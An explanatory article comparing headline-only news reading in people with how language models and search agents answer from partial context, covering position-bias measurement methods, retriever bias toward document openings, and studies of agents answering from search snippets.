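# Do language models reason from partial context the way headline readers do?

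## Headline reading in people, and how a language model receives text

People often react to a news story after seeing only its headline, or the headline and the short summary beneath it. They form a view of the event, comment on it and share the link without opening the article. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can similarly give an answer that fits a document's title but misstates what the document says further down. Whether the two cases have more in common depends on how people read news stories and how models process text.

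### Sharing without clicking

In the largest study of headline reading in people, *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, Sundar, Snyder and colleagues (2024) analysed over 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020 and found that users shared about 75% of the links without clicking on them. Politically extreme content and content that matched the user's own politics drew more shares without clicks.

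The count comes from a dataset that Meta, Facebook's parent company, opened to researchers. For each link and each demographic group, it gives how many users saw a post with the link, how many clicked and how many shared, but it doesn't follow individuals. According to Meta's *Private environment data tables*, a separate column counts users who shared such a post but "did not actually click on the link themselves". Meta also adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can work out from them what a particular person did.

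An earlier analysis of the same dataset seems to disagree. *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* (Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner, 2021) put unclicked shares at about 42% for the average link. Most of the gap probably comes from how the total was calculated. Bailey and colleagues took Meta's "shares" column to hold only the shares that followed a click, so they added the unclicked shares to it to get a total. But Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* states that the true number of shares is always greater than the number of unclicked ones, which suggests that the "shares" column already includes them. If so, the 2021 total counts unclicked shares twice. For every 100 shares in that total, 42 are unclicked and the real total is 58, so the unclicked proportion is 42 out of 58, or about 72%. This matches the later figure only approximately, since an error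 in Meta's data had left half of US users out of the 2021 analysis.

Even if the 75% figure is accurate, it is only indirect evidence about reading. Someone who read a story on the newspaper's own site in the morning and reshared it on Facebook in the evening counts as not having clicked. Eugene Cho Snyder, the second author, concedes in an account from NJIT, the New Jersey Institute of Technology, that some users may have studied a post in ways other than clicking. Dolan (2024), in *Study finds 75% of Facebook shares are made without reading the content*, mentions people who reshare familiar material without revisiting it. Meta warns that the number might help to identify organised campaigns, in which case it reveals little about anyone's reading habits. Clicks can also overstate reading, because a person can open a page and leave after one sentence. A share is even weaker evidence of belief,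 because some people share an article to debunk it, as Bailey and colleagues point out.

In Penn State's announcement, lead author S. Shyam Sundar nonetheless says the result supports the theory that many users go by headlines and blurbs. That's plausible, but the counts alone aren't enough to establish it. Figures on reading itself are lower. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, whose data appear in UT Austin's *Sharing on Social Media Makes Us Overconfident in Our Knowledge* (2022), found that 51% of people who "read" an online news story read all of it, 26% read part, and 22% looked at just the headline or a few lines.

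Experiments at UT Austin bear more directly on how unread articles affect people. Researchers gave 98 undergraduates a set of online articles and let them read, share or do both. Reading raised both what the students knew and what they thought they knew. Sharing was associated with a rise in what they thought they knew, even when they had not read the article.

### Why stopping early is often sensible

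News writers expect readers to stop early, so they put the most important facts first and the rest in descending order of importance. This convention is called the inverted pyramid. Ohio State's *Inverted pyramid style*, a textbook chapter, gives two reasons for it. Readers get the crucial details quickly and can decide whether to go on, and editors who need space can cut from the bottom.

The inverted pyramid is younger than the newspaper. As an example of the older style, Poynter (2003), a journalism institute, cites William Howard Russell's 1854 dispatch on the Charge of the Light Brigade, which kept the news until the end. Early telegraph rates of a penny a character then gave reporters a reason to be brief. Historians who went through American Civil War newspapers found many articles still in the old chronological style, despite a popular story that reporters put the news first in case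 somebody cut the wires. One of these historians, David Mindich, dates the inverted pyramid to the coverage of Lincoln's assassination in 1865, though others dispute this. The convention has since spread well beyond newspapers. The Australian Government Style Manual's *Inverted pyramid structure* recommends it for most content because people could stop reading at any time.

In *Text Skimming*, Duggan and Payne (2009) tested whether selective reading helps when time is short. They gave students texts of about 3,000 words and enough time to read roughly half. In the first experiment, each student skimmed one whole text and read half of another straight through. Students remembered the important ideas better after skimming, but did no better on minor details or on inferences from the text. In a second experiment, skimming had no advantage over reading the first or second half of every paragraph.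 Reading times and eye-tracking showed that skimmers focused on the earlier parts of paragraphs, the tops of pages and the earlier pages of the document.

Duggan and Payne explain this as satisficing, which means settling for what is good enough. A reader continues with a passage until the rate of new information drops below some threshold, then jumps to the start of the next passage. When time is short, beginnings are a good place to read because they tend to contain important material and hint at whether the middle is worth reading. But skimming gains nothing if the writer has spread the important facts evenly through the text, and it does harm if the decisive fact is near the end.

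In an invented article headlined "Pell to stay on as head of Norwick Ferries", the first eight paragraphs describe the company's plans under Ruth Pell. Late on Friday, the newspaper added a ninth paragraph reporting that Pell had resigned and the board had put Martin Gath in charge, but it did not change the headline. Someone who reads only the headline will believe that Pell still runs the company, which is a reasonable belief by the usual standards of news reading.

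### How a text reaches a model

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. "Ferry" might be a single token, while an unusual name such as "Norwick" might take two or three. The context is all the text a model has when it produces an answer: the operator's instructions, the user's question, the conversation so far and any document that the user pasted in or a search tool fetched. Apart from the context, the model has only what training left in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. If a web page's text is not in the context, the model can use only those facts from the page that its training also covered.

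The model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the list at one position take in information from other positions. For each token, the model computes a score against every token it can draw on, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own weights. A feed-forward module then transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the context, and runs the computation again for the token after that.

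Most chatbots process each token using only that token and the ones before it, a rule called causal attention. The model can therefore use the headline when it processes "Gath" in paragraph nine, but not the other way around. If the question follows the article, the model can use both the headline and paragraph nine to answer it.

Every token in the context goes through this computation. Some newer designs reduce the computation by letting a token draw on only some of the earlier tokens, but they still process each one. So a model with the full article in its context can't stop after the headline, or jump from the second paragraph to the end, as a person can. But some parts of the article can contribute much more than others. Because the weights add up to one, a larger weight on the headline leaves less for everything else, and the weight on paragraph nine can come close to zero. Even then,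 information from paragraph nine can also reach the answer through other tokens and later layers.

### Three routes to the same wrong answer

Suppose someone asks a model who runs Norwick Ferries, and it answers "Pell". A headline reader would say the same. The model could have reached that answer in three quite different ways, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

One is that the article never reached the context. A search tool returned the headline with a short extract, and the model answered from those without opening the page, as search agents often do. This is the true counterpart of sharing an article without clicking on it. A model can also receive only part of a page. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested how AI search services handle web pages and found that xAI's service reads only the first 0.5 MB of a page and does not tell the user. That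 is roughly 80,000 words of plain text, or fewer when the page's code counts toward the limit, so the limit matters mainly for long documents. Short articles can also be incomplete, because none of the services read content that appears only through JavaScript, code that normally runs in the reader's browser. If a newspaper loaded its corrections that way, the model would receive the eight paragraphs about Pell without the correction.

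*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested whether models made errors because they hadn't opened the relevant page, by putting that page in the prompt and checking whether the errors went away. The test used sports claims that had recently gone out of date. When gemma-4-31b had to find the page in a list of search results, it endorsed the outdated claim 14 times out of 50, and in all 14 cases it had opened no page. With the page in its prompt, it made the error 0 times out of 50. The smaller qwen3-8b improved only from 16 errors in 49 to 8 in 49. An unopened page can't explain those 8 errors, because the text was already in the prompt.

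The second possibility is that the model has the whole article in its context but gives the ninth paragraph too little weight against the headline and the eight paragraphs that agree with it. People do something similar. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* summarises research indicating that a misleading headline may affect readers' judgement of a subject even when the article does not match it. Opening the full article does not fix this problem, but moving the correction to the first paragraph might.

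Walters and colleagues found some evidence that the arrangement of a context matters even when its documents stay the same. A model that searches in several steps normally has the question at the start of its context, before all the pages it retrieves. When the researchers restated the full prompt after each opened page, 41 of the 157 checks that had failed now passed (about 26%), ranging from 4.5% to 57.1% across the six model configurations. Restating the question repeats it as well as moving it closer to the answer, so the improvement can't be attributed to position alone.

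The remaining possibility is that the model uses the article, but what it learned in training overrides it. Years of web pages name Pell as the head of Norwick Ferries. In that case, paragraph nine shifts the computation towards "Gath", but not enough to change the answer. Researchers call what a model has stored from training its parametric knowledge, and *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a paper on such conflicts in computer code, defines it as the model's response to a question in isolation. This explanation can therefore be tested by asking the model who runs the company with no article in the context. If it doesn't say "Pell", a trained answer is unlikely to be the cause.

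A model given one clear source usually follows it, even when its training supplied a different answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that four of five models followed a single source at least 94% of the time when nothing in the prompt mentioned the competing trained answer. The same paper cites a finding that even an irrelevant passage, such as one on medieval poetry before a question about a film director, made models disregard an answer they had learned in over 60% of cases. Models therefore don't generally stick to their trained answers, but the ferry article is a harder case because its headline repeats the old answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between context and memory from conflicts between different pieces of context. The ferry article presents both at once, and its headline agrees with the training data.

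Walters and colleagues studied a similar conflict inside three models, using footballers who had changed clubs. At each layer, they converted the model's intermediate state into scores for the old and new clubs. In the failed cases for qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b, the new club led at first in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the final ones. The page therefore affected the computation in these cases, though not enough to determine the answer. In gemma-4-31b's failed cases, the old club's score rose first and stayed ahead. The prompt itself stated the old club, in a list headed "Here is what you know", so the experiment can't separate the influence of training from that of a false statement in the context. The researchers also didn't alter the computation to see which part was responsible.

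*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes two candidate mechanisms from earlier work. Attention heads may fail to retain information from the context while the model writes, or feed-forward modules may overwrite that information with trained knowledge. Neither mechanism suggests an easy fix. *Memory vs. Context?* cites evidence that heads favouring the context and those favouring memory can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not reliably make a model follow the document.

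## How partial reading is measured

To find out why a model still names Pell as the head of Norwick Ferries, a researcher can log what the model opened or run it many times with one feature of the input changed. Most of the tests look for position bias, which is a change in a model's output caused by moving information without changing its content. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) uses much the same definition and varies one aspect of the arrangement at a time, holding the others at their starting values. Many of the problems below arise when a test changes more than one thing at once without anyone noticing.

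### Logging which pages an agent opened

A search agent is a model that can call tools, typically one for searching and one for opening pages. Because software logs each call, a researcher can check whether the right page appeared in the results, whether the agent opened it, and what it answered. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tracks these steps separately to distinguish pages the agent never found from pages it found but didn't open.

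Walters and colleagues use the log to sort answers into three groups. In the first, snippet-only answers, the model opened no page and saw only snippets, the short extracts under each result's title. In the second, the model cited a page it opened, and in the third, it opened pages but cited none of them. Whatever query a model typed, the researchers gave it the same ten results for a given fact, including the correct page. Otherwise, one model might open fewer pages simply because its searches returned more informative snippets. Because the results are fixed, the test can't detect bad search queries.

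A search snippet can give an agent the evidence it needs even if the agent never opens the page. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave their agents snippets only nine words long, yet many still revealed which answer the document supported. Researchers therefore need to check what the snippets contained as well as which pages the agent opened.

A log showing that the model opened a page also doesn't prove that it used the page, or even received all of it. In the frozen test, the tool delivered pages in portions of 40,000 characters, so one call might not include the end of a long page. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's search service often quoted the old version of a page after fetching the new one. They think the service answers from a stored copy, which the fetch refreshes only for the next question. If so, the logged visit had no effect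 on the answer.

Agents also choose when to open pages, which complicates comparisons between answers given with and without opening one. Suppose 12% of snippet-only answers are wrong, against 4% of answers given after opening a page. Some of that gap may arise because the agent opens pages for different kinds of questions. To measure the effect of opening a page, the researcher has to control whether the agent sees it, as Walters and colleagues did by putting the page in the prompt.

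An agent that opens nothing may also be answering from memory, so researchers ask the same questions "closed book", without any documents. If a model already answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, researchers can learn little from those 40 about whether it used the documents. Walters and colleagues chose facts that had changed after the models' training, and added unchanged facts as controls to see how often the models failed even when nothing had changed. Even so, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly without searching, perhaps because some changes are partly predictable. Xiao and Yu invented all the people and events. This makes a memorized answer very unlikely, but it also removes familiar names, which are part of what makes the ferry article hard.

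### Moving one fact through a context

Once the full text is in the context, a researcher can test position directly by moving one relevant passage and plotting accuracy against its place. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, put a short relevant text at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant padding. The question, the relevant text and the total length stay the same. They then calculate three indices from the accuracy at each place:

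- Primacy index (PriMi) = accuracy at the beginning − accuracy in the middle.
- Recency index (ReCi) = accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle.
- Lost-in-the-middle index (LiMi) = PriMi + ReCi if both are above zero, and otherwise 0.

With invented results for a short and a long context, the indices come out as follows.

| | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, fact at the beginning | 90% | 65% |
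| Accuracy, fact in the middle | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy, fact at the end | 85% | 85% |
| PriMi | 20 points | −5 points |
| ReCi | 15 points | 15 points |
| LiMi | 35 points | 0 |

Position can still affect accuracy when LiMi is zero. In the long context, accuracy differs by 20 points between the beginning and the end, but LiMi is zero because the middle is no longer the worst place. A small change in accuracy can also change LiMi sharply. If accuracy at the beginning of the long context were 70%, LiMi would be 0, but at 71% it would be 1 + 15 = 16 points. In a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer would make that difference. It's safer to look at all three accuracies than at LiMi alone.

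An input of 8,000 tokens fills an 8,000-token context window (the most text a model can take in) but only about 6% of a 128,000-token window. Veseli and colleagues therefore define relative length as the input's length divided by the window's, and repeat the test at several relative lengths. If a researcher moves a fact later by adding padding in front of it, both the fact's position and the input's total length change, and either could explain a drop in accuracy.

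When the question comes at the end, moving a fact later also moves it closer to the question, so an apparent recency effect could be an effect of distance. Putting the question first helps separate the two effects, but not perfectly, because under causal attention the model can use the question while processing the document only when the question comes first.

The padding matters too. A paragraph about harbour weather is irrelevant, but one about the new head of a rival ferry company offers a plausible wrong answer. Such distractors may lower accuracy wherever the right fact appears. Veseli and colleagues did not repeat the relevant text as padding, because that would put the fact in several places at once and spoil the test.

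They also ran the questions without padding, because if a model can't answer from the relevant text alone, its results with padding can't show whether position matters. Each item has two questions. For example, given "Julie is younger than Julian" and "Samantha is younger than Julie", one question asks whether Julie is younger than Julian, which the text states, and the other asks whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which requires combining the two facts. This helps distinguish failing to find a fact from failing to reason with it. The answers are true or false, so guessing scores about 50%. A model that scores near 50% at every position will have a flat accuracy curve even though it isn't using the text well anywhere.

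### Swapping two sources

The ferry article contains two competing answers, so moving one fact through filler only partly resembles it. An order-swap test uses two sources that disagree and exchanges their positions. Xiao and Yu, for instance, give the agent a first page of results with one document supporting the wrong answer, one supporting the right answer and one neutral document, and swap only the documents that disagree. The effect is:

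wrong-answer rate with the wrong source first − wrong-answer rate with the right source first

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to 60 of 200 questions when the wrong source comes first, and to 30 of the same 200 when the right source comes first. The rates are 30% and 15%, so the effect is 15 percentage points. A negative number would mean the model favours the later source.

Asking the same questions in both orders shows which errors occur in both and which occur in only one. For example, a model might get 25 questions wrong both times, 35 only when the wrong source is first, and 5 only when the right source is first. If order made no difference, the 40 answers that changed should split about evenly, and a split of 35 to 5 would be very unlikely by chance. Xiao and Yu use McNemar's test, which is based on this comparison.

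Answers also change for reasons unrelated to order, because many models choose their words partly at random. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) treats roughly equal numbers of changes in both directions as a sign of randomness. That's reasonable but not conclusive, since a model could favour the first source on some questions and the last on others, and the two effects would cancel out. Rerunning identical inputs is a more direct check. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, did this for citations in AI search answers and found that 15% of yes-or-no decisions about what to cite changed.

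Raw rankings are poor evidence of position bias because search engines try to put the best pages first, so a model may cite the top result often because it is a better page. In their main experiment, Selvam and Ghosh addressed this by freezing the record of a search, swapping two pages that both supported the same fact, and regenerating only the final answer. Software checked that nothing else in the record had changed.

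Tests that change the order of evidence need checks because the instructions can move with it. In *Same evidence, different judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied images and recordings that conflict with a written description. An earlier design swapped the image with a block containing both the description and the instructions. When they kept the instructions before both sources, the order effect reversed direction on the same examples. They also repeated the swap with an unrelated description and subtracted that shift from the one found with the conflicting description. For example, if a swap shifts answers by 15 points with conflicting text and 4 points with unrelated text, 11 points depend on the conflict.

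Even a clean swap can't explain why a model prefers one source. The model may trust the newer report, or it may just find one name more likely than the other. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, separates these by also exchanging which answer each source supports. Applied to an old and a new report about Norwick Ferries, with invented results, the design has four versions:

| Old report names | New report names | Comes first | Model answers "Gath" |
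|---|---|---|---|
| Pell | Gath | Old report | 80% |
| Pell | Gath | New report | 60% |
| Gath | Pell | Old report | 30% |
| Gath | Pell | New report | 50% |

The model answers "Gath" 70% of the time on average when the new report names him and 40% when the old one does, so being in the new report adds 30 points. It answers "Gath" 65% of the time when his report comes last and 45% when it comes first, so coming last adds 20 points. The overall average is 55%, a slight preference for the name itself. With only the top two rows, a researcher could still measure the 20-point effect of position, but couldn't tell how much of the 70% came from the report being new and how much from the name. Fitch measures log-probabilities instead of percentages and reports half of each gap, which would be 15 and 10 points here.

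Measuring the position effect takes more than one wording, because Fitch found that its size varied about fivefold between wordings of the same disagreement. Multiple-choice tests also need to control for the position of the answer options. *BayesBench* (2026) puts each option in every position and averages the results. This removes the bias exactly only if a given position adds the same amount to any option's probability.

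The way refusals are counted can change the result a great deal. In the example with 60 and 30 wrong answers, suppose the model declines to choose on 120 of the 200 questions in each order. If refusals count as "not wrong", as they do in Xiao and Yu, the difference is still 15 points. If they are left out, the error rates are 60 of 80 and 30 of 80, a difference of 37.5 points. Walters and colleagues leave refusals out of their accuracy figures, so the two papers' error rates aren't directly comparable. Leaving refusals out can also mean that the two orders are compared on different questions, because the model may refuse different ones in each.

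### Placing a correction at different depths

A test closer to the ferry story would keep the headline and the paragraphs about Pell, and move only the paragraph that reports her resignation. In a 20-paragraph version, this correction might be paragraph 2, 6, 10, 14 or 19. The researcher would count how often the model answers "Gath" at each position. A version without the correction would show how often the model answers "Gath" anyway, and a version with only the correction would show whether the model can understand that paragraph in isolation.

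Suppose the model gives the corrected name, "Gath", 90% of the time when the correction is in paragraph 2, 70% when it is in paragraph 10 and 95% when it is in paragraph 19. The 95% doesn't show that the model identified the correction as a correction, because a model that tends to answer with whichever name appears last would do equally well. The test therefore needs a second set of articles in which the outdated claim comes last and the dates make clear which claim is current.

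*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) deals with this by labelling documents with their dates where known, listing them in no particular order, and telling the model to find the latest value that still holds. The newest information can then appear anywhere in the context. But the instruction makes the task easier than ordinary reading because it warns the model that some documents are out of date.

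*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) instead varies when an agent encounters false information: at the start of its research, midway through, or just before it writes its conclusions. False information that arrives late resembles a late correction in reverse. But timing is not quite the same as depth in an article, because an agent that encounters a false claim early can still search for evidence against it, while a model with a finished article in its context can't.

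The correction needs wording that makes sense wherever it appears in the article, such as "Ruth Pell resigned as head of Norwick Ferries on Friday". "She has now resigned" makes little sense before the article has introduced Pell, so moving that sentence to paragraph 2 changes its clarity as well as its position.

### Cutting off the text

Truncation is the simplest way to imitate a headline reader. The researcher gives the model only the opening of an article, then the full text, and compares the outputs. If the model gives the same answer both times for 85 of 100 articles, that doesn't show it ignored the rest of those 85, because the full text may support the same answer as the opening.

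A model that gives the same answer from an article's opening as from the full article may still have used the rest when given the full article. In an inverted-pyramid article, the rest usually agrees with the opening, so a careful reader who finished the article would give the same answer.

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tests whether models use context in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text supports a statement. Models trained on the statements alone can beat chance because their wording gives clues to the answer. The researchers took examples that such models got right and edited the text those models had not seen so that the correct answer changed. Models given the full input could still respond to the edits. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended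 the method to more tasks and found that some models do rely on partial input, depending on the task and data.

The equivalent test for the 85 articles keeps each opening and rewrites the ending to support a different answer. If 70 answers then change as they should, the model can use the endings of at least those 70 articles. The other 15 need closer study, because the model may have used the new ending but given the opening more weight.

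An opening is also shorter than the full text, so a difference in results could come from length alone. Comparing the opening with an ending of similar length helps rule this out. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) made this comparison with draft solutions to 198 mathematics problems. The full draft led to only two more correct answers than its ending did, but the margin of error allowed a difference of about five percentage points, so the test couldn't show that the two were equally useful. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) adds mixtures of opening and ending, and a selection of sentences that share words with the question.

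Software sometimes truncates text that the researcher believes the model received. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, discloses that it cuts the end off documents that are too long. In some earlier runs of *Mostly Reading* (2026), a 512-token limit cut documents of 871 to 1,257 tokens to about 330. A researcher who missed such a limit would blame the model for ignoring text it never received. Truncation can also affect grading. Xiao and Yu discovered that their system had graded some answers on only the first 2,000 characters, and they had to regrade 342 of them.

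### Tracing a summary back to its source

Researchers look at which parts of the source a summary draws on, because a summary has no single right answer to count. In *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023) find every place in the source where each distinct pair of neighbouring words in a summary occurs. They divide the source into 20 equal bins by word count and calculate the share of matches in each.

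The share of a summary's matches that fall in the first four bins means little without a baseline. If a model's summary has half its matches there, that is 30 points more than the 20% an even spread would give, but only 15 points more than summaries written by people if those have 35% there. An even spread is a poor baseline for news because the opening really is more important. Human summaries account for that, but their writers may have relied too heavily on openings themselves.

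Word matching can count passages that the summary didn't draw on, because a name like "Norwick Ferries" may occur in every paragraph. It also misses facts that the summary rephrases, and it doesn't measure whether the summary is accurate.

Ravaut and colleagues therefore use a second method that matches whole sentences. It adds source sentences one at a time, as long as each addition improves the single-word overlap with the summary. It counts only text that fits in the model's context window, since the model can't summarize text it never received. Neither method shows whether a summary draws on the opening because it comes first or because it is important. To separate the two, the researchers move one relevant document to different positions among unrelated ones and measure how the quality of the summary changes.

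### Looking inside the model

Raw attention weights don't reliably measure contributions to a model's output, as Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) note in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, citing earlier work. A weight of 0.6 on the headline and 0.01 on paragraph nine doesn't prove headline reading, because the information at the headline's position may do nothing to favour "Pell" over "Gath", and other heads or later layers may cancel its effect. A high weight on a word in paragraph nine is ambiguous too, because in later layers that position also contains information from the headline.

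Layer conductance uses gradients to estimate how much each position in the input contributes to the model's score for the next token. A gradient measures how much that score would change if one of the model's internal numbers changed slightly. The method starts from a blank input and moves gradually to the real one. At each step, it multiplies the gradient for each of a position's internal numbers by the amount that number changed. The sum of these results over all steps is the position's estimated contribution.

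Some words matter more than others wherever they appear, so Rahimi and colleagues slide a ten-word window through the text one word at a time. Each word they count occupies all ten positions. They then calculate the share of total importance in the first 20% of positions and in the last 20%. If importance were even, both shares would be 0.2. A share of 0.25 for the first positions would indicate a weak primacy effect, and a share of 0.4 for the last would indicate a strong recency effect. They also scramble the words to check whether the pattern depends on the meaning of the text.

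Conductance is still an approximation, and predicting the next word from ten words is very different from answering a question about an article. A large contribution to one score also doesn't prove that the final answer depends on it. Activation patching tests that more directly. The researcher replaces the model's internal numbers for paragraph nine with those from a version in which Pell stays, then checks whether the answer changes from "Gath" to "Pell".

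## Search agents that answer from titles and snippets

When someone asks a search agent who runs Norwick Ferries, a retriever ranks pages by how well they match the query. The agent then receives titles and snippets, opens some of the pages or none, and answers. It may miss the news that Martin Gath has replaced Ruth Pell because the retriever ranks the article too low for the agent to see it, the snippet only repeats the headline, or the agent, like a headline reader, doesn't open the page.

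### How retrievers undervalue late content

Many retrievers use an embedding model to turn the query and each document into lists of numbers, then rank documents by how similar their lists are to the query's. One list represents a whole document, and the opening often influences it most. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects search results in *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*. They used questions about the beginning, middle or end of passages of 500 to 1,024 words, and scored each retriever out of 100 on how high it ranked the right passage in its first ten results.

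| Retriever | Type | Answer at the beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word matching | 89.6 | 89.6 | 88.8 |
| text-embedding-3-large | Embedding | 86.1 | 83.8 | 82.1 |
| NV-embed-v2 | Embedding | 87.4 | 88.4 | 88.1 |
| colbertv2.0 | One list of numbers per token | 88.7 | 77.8 | 64.3 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | Reranker | 95.2 | 95.2 | 94.7 |

The questions differ between columns, but those about endings don't seem to be harder, because BM25, which ignores where in a passage a word occurs, scores almost the same in all three. The reranker, which processes the query and the passage together, is also steady. But rerankers are too slow to score every document, so search systems usually apply them to a short list from a faster retriever. A reranker can move the ferry article up that list but can't add it if the retriever left it out.

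*PosIR* (2026), a later benchmark, compares documents of similar length so that length alone can't explain a drop in the score. According to *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026), PosIR's results for ten embedding models show a widespread position bias that is stronger in longer documents. Most of the models favour early content, though NV-Embed-v2 favours late content.

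Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, found that training can bias a retriever toward any part of a document. They trained four retrievers from each of eight pretrained models with different designs, using about 41,000 examples per retriever. The answers were at the beginning of the documents for one retriever, in the middle for another, at the end for a third, and spread evenly across all three positions for the fourth. Every model came to favour the position it was trained on. For answers near the start of a passage, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 (out of 1) after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on endings. For answers closest to the end, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702, respectively. Training on evenly spread answers shrank the relative drop from a model's best position to its worst by 56–87%.

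A retriever biased towards openings can score higher on standard benchmarks. On three common ones, the retrievers that Yu and colleagues trained on beginnings averaged 0.393, against 0.345 for those trained evenly. In two of the three, most of the evidence is near the start of the document. A developer who chose a retriever by its average score would therefore pick the one more likely to miss evidence later in a document. The opening of a query can also matter more than the rest. Tran (2026) found in *Reading a Legal Question Word by Word* that retrievers typically ranked the right article first after only six or seven content words.

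None of these experiments tested a complete commercial search engine, so they don't show how often ChatGPT or a similar product misses a page for this reason.

### How much agents rely on snippets

Snippets help an agent decide what to open. When *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) removed the 25-token snippets from search results and changed nothing else, accuracy fell by 2.9 to 6.8 points across three document collections. The agent made more calls without snippets, but the extra calls didn't make up for the lost accuracy.

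Snippets can also contain the answer. In *LIVENEWSBENCH*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) gave 13 models 200 questions about news from November and December 2025, allowing up to five searches and five page visits per question. All 13 models searched more often than they visited pages, and the researchers conclude that models rely more on snippets than on full pages. That comparison is weak evidence by itself, because one search returns ten snippets and one good page may be enough to answer a question.

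Qwen3 8B averaged 0.1 page visits per question, so it must have opened no pages for at least 85% of the questions. Its accuracy still rose from 3.5% without search to 49.5% with it, so most of the improvement must have come from snippets. DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking averaged 2.6 visits and got 84.5% right. We can't credit the difference to reading, because GPT-OSS-120B averaged 1.6 visits and got only 27.0% right. Models also differ in how reliably they use the tools. Kimi K2 Thinking made calls in the wrong format in 44% of samples.

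Search agents sometimes can't read the full page. *Needle in the Web* (2025) describes an agent, Search-R1, whose tool returns only the pieces of a page that overlap with the snippet, so the right page could appear in the results without the model receiving the passage that contained the answer. All three open-source agents in that test also frequently got empty responses or error messages when they tried to load a page, even from large sites such as CNN.

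*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 613 users' donated conversations with commercial chatbots. ChatGPT's searches returned an average of 43 results per user prompt, and DeepSeek's returned 14. The researchers didn't measure which pages the chatbots opened, but they compared the answers with the search results. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in results that the answer did not cite. A user who checks every citation may therefore not see the results that support a claim.

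### Facts that changed after training

Snippets are riskiest when their information used to be correct. In a prompt dated 8 August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna ran one search, limited to PayPal's website, and received 18 results. It opened none of them, answered yes, and cited an outdated article on the site.

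This was one of 225 facts that had changed since the models' training. They included 62 additions to drug labels, 52 financial facts such as quarterly revenue, 47 athletes' transfers between clubs and 43 deaths. The rest were changes in senior company officers and reclassifications of chemicals. Luna answered using OpenAI's own search tool. Luna and six other configurations (five models, one run both with and without extended reasoning) then worked from the fixed ten-result menus described earlier, which covered 223 of the facts.

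| Model | Searches with no page opened | Accuracy on open questions | Answers with a citation that contradicts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own search | 53.6% | 93.5% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, fixed menu | 9.9% | 91.8% | 1.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4% | 94.4% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.6% | 92.4% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.9% | 95.4% | 3.7% |
| gemma-4-31b | 64.6% | 92.0% | 4.9% |
| gemma-4-31b, with reasoning | 56.5% | 89.6% | 6.4% |
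| qwen3-8b | 76.0% | 85.8% | 9.4% |

Opening more pages was not reliably associated with better answers to open questions, such as which club a player belongs to. Gemma-4-31b almost matched gpt-oss-120b, although it skipped the pages far more often. Luna did slightly better with its own search tool, where it opened fewer pages, but that tool also returned about 23 results per search, so the two settings differ in much more than how often Luna opened a page. The gap between models was wider when the prompt stated a current or outdated claim and asked whether it was accurate. On those questions, gemma-4-31b scored 77.2% and gpt-oss-120b scored 93.1%.

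Across the seven fixed-menu configurations, models gave the outdated fact in 6.4% of snippet-only answers (87 of 1,366), 1.7% of answers where they opened a page but didn't cite it, and 1.3% of answers where they cited a page they had opened (8 of 632). These figures are correlational, and the weakest model, qwen3-8b, opened pages least.

The topic also matters. Among the open-weight models, snippet-only answers about sports were outdated 20.2% of the time (53 of 262), compared with 2.1% when the model cited a page it had opened. Without the sports answers, the overall rates were roughly 3% for snippet-only answers and 1% for answers citing an opened page. The rate for sports was probably higher because models that read only the snippets often saw both the old and the new club. At least one snippet named the new club for 72% of the sports facts, and at least one named the old club for 70%.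 For drug labels, the snippets contained the new information only 8% of the time and never contained the outdated version.

Some questions were also harder in general. On prompts where Luna had given an outdated answer with its own search, the fixed-menu runs gave outdated answers 12.9% of the time, compared with 5.0% on prompts Luna had got right.

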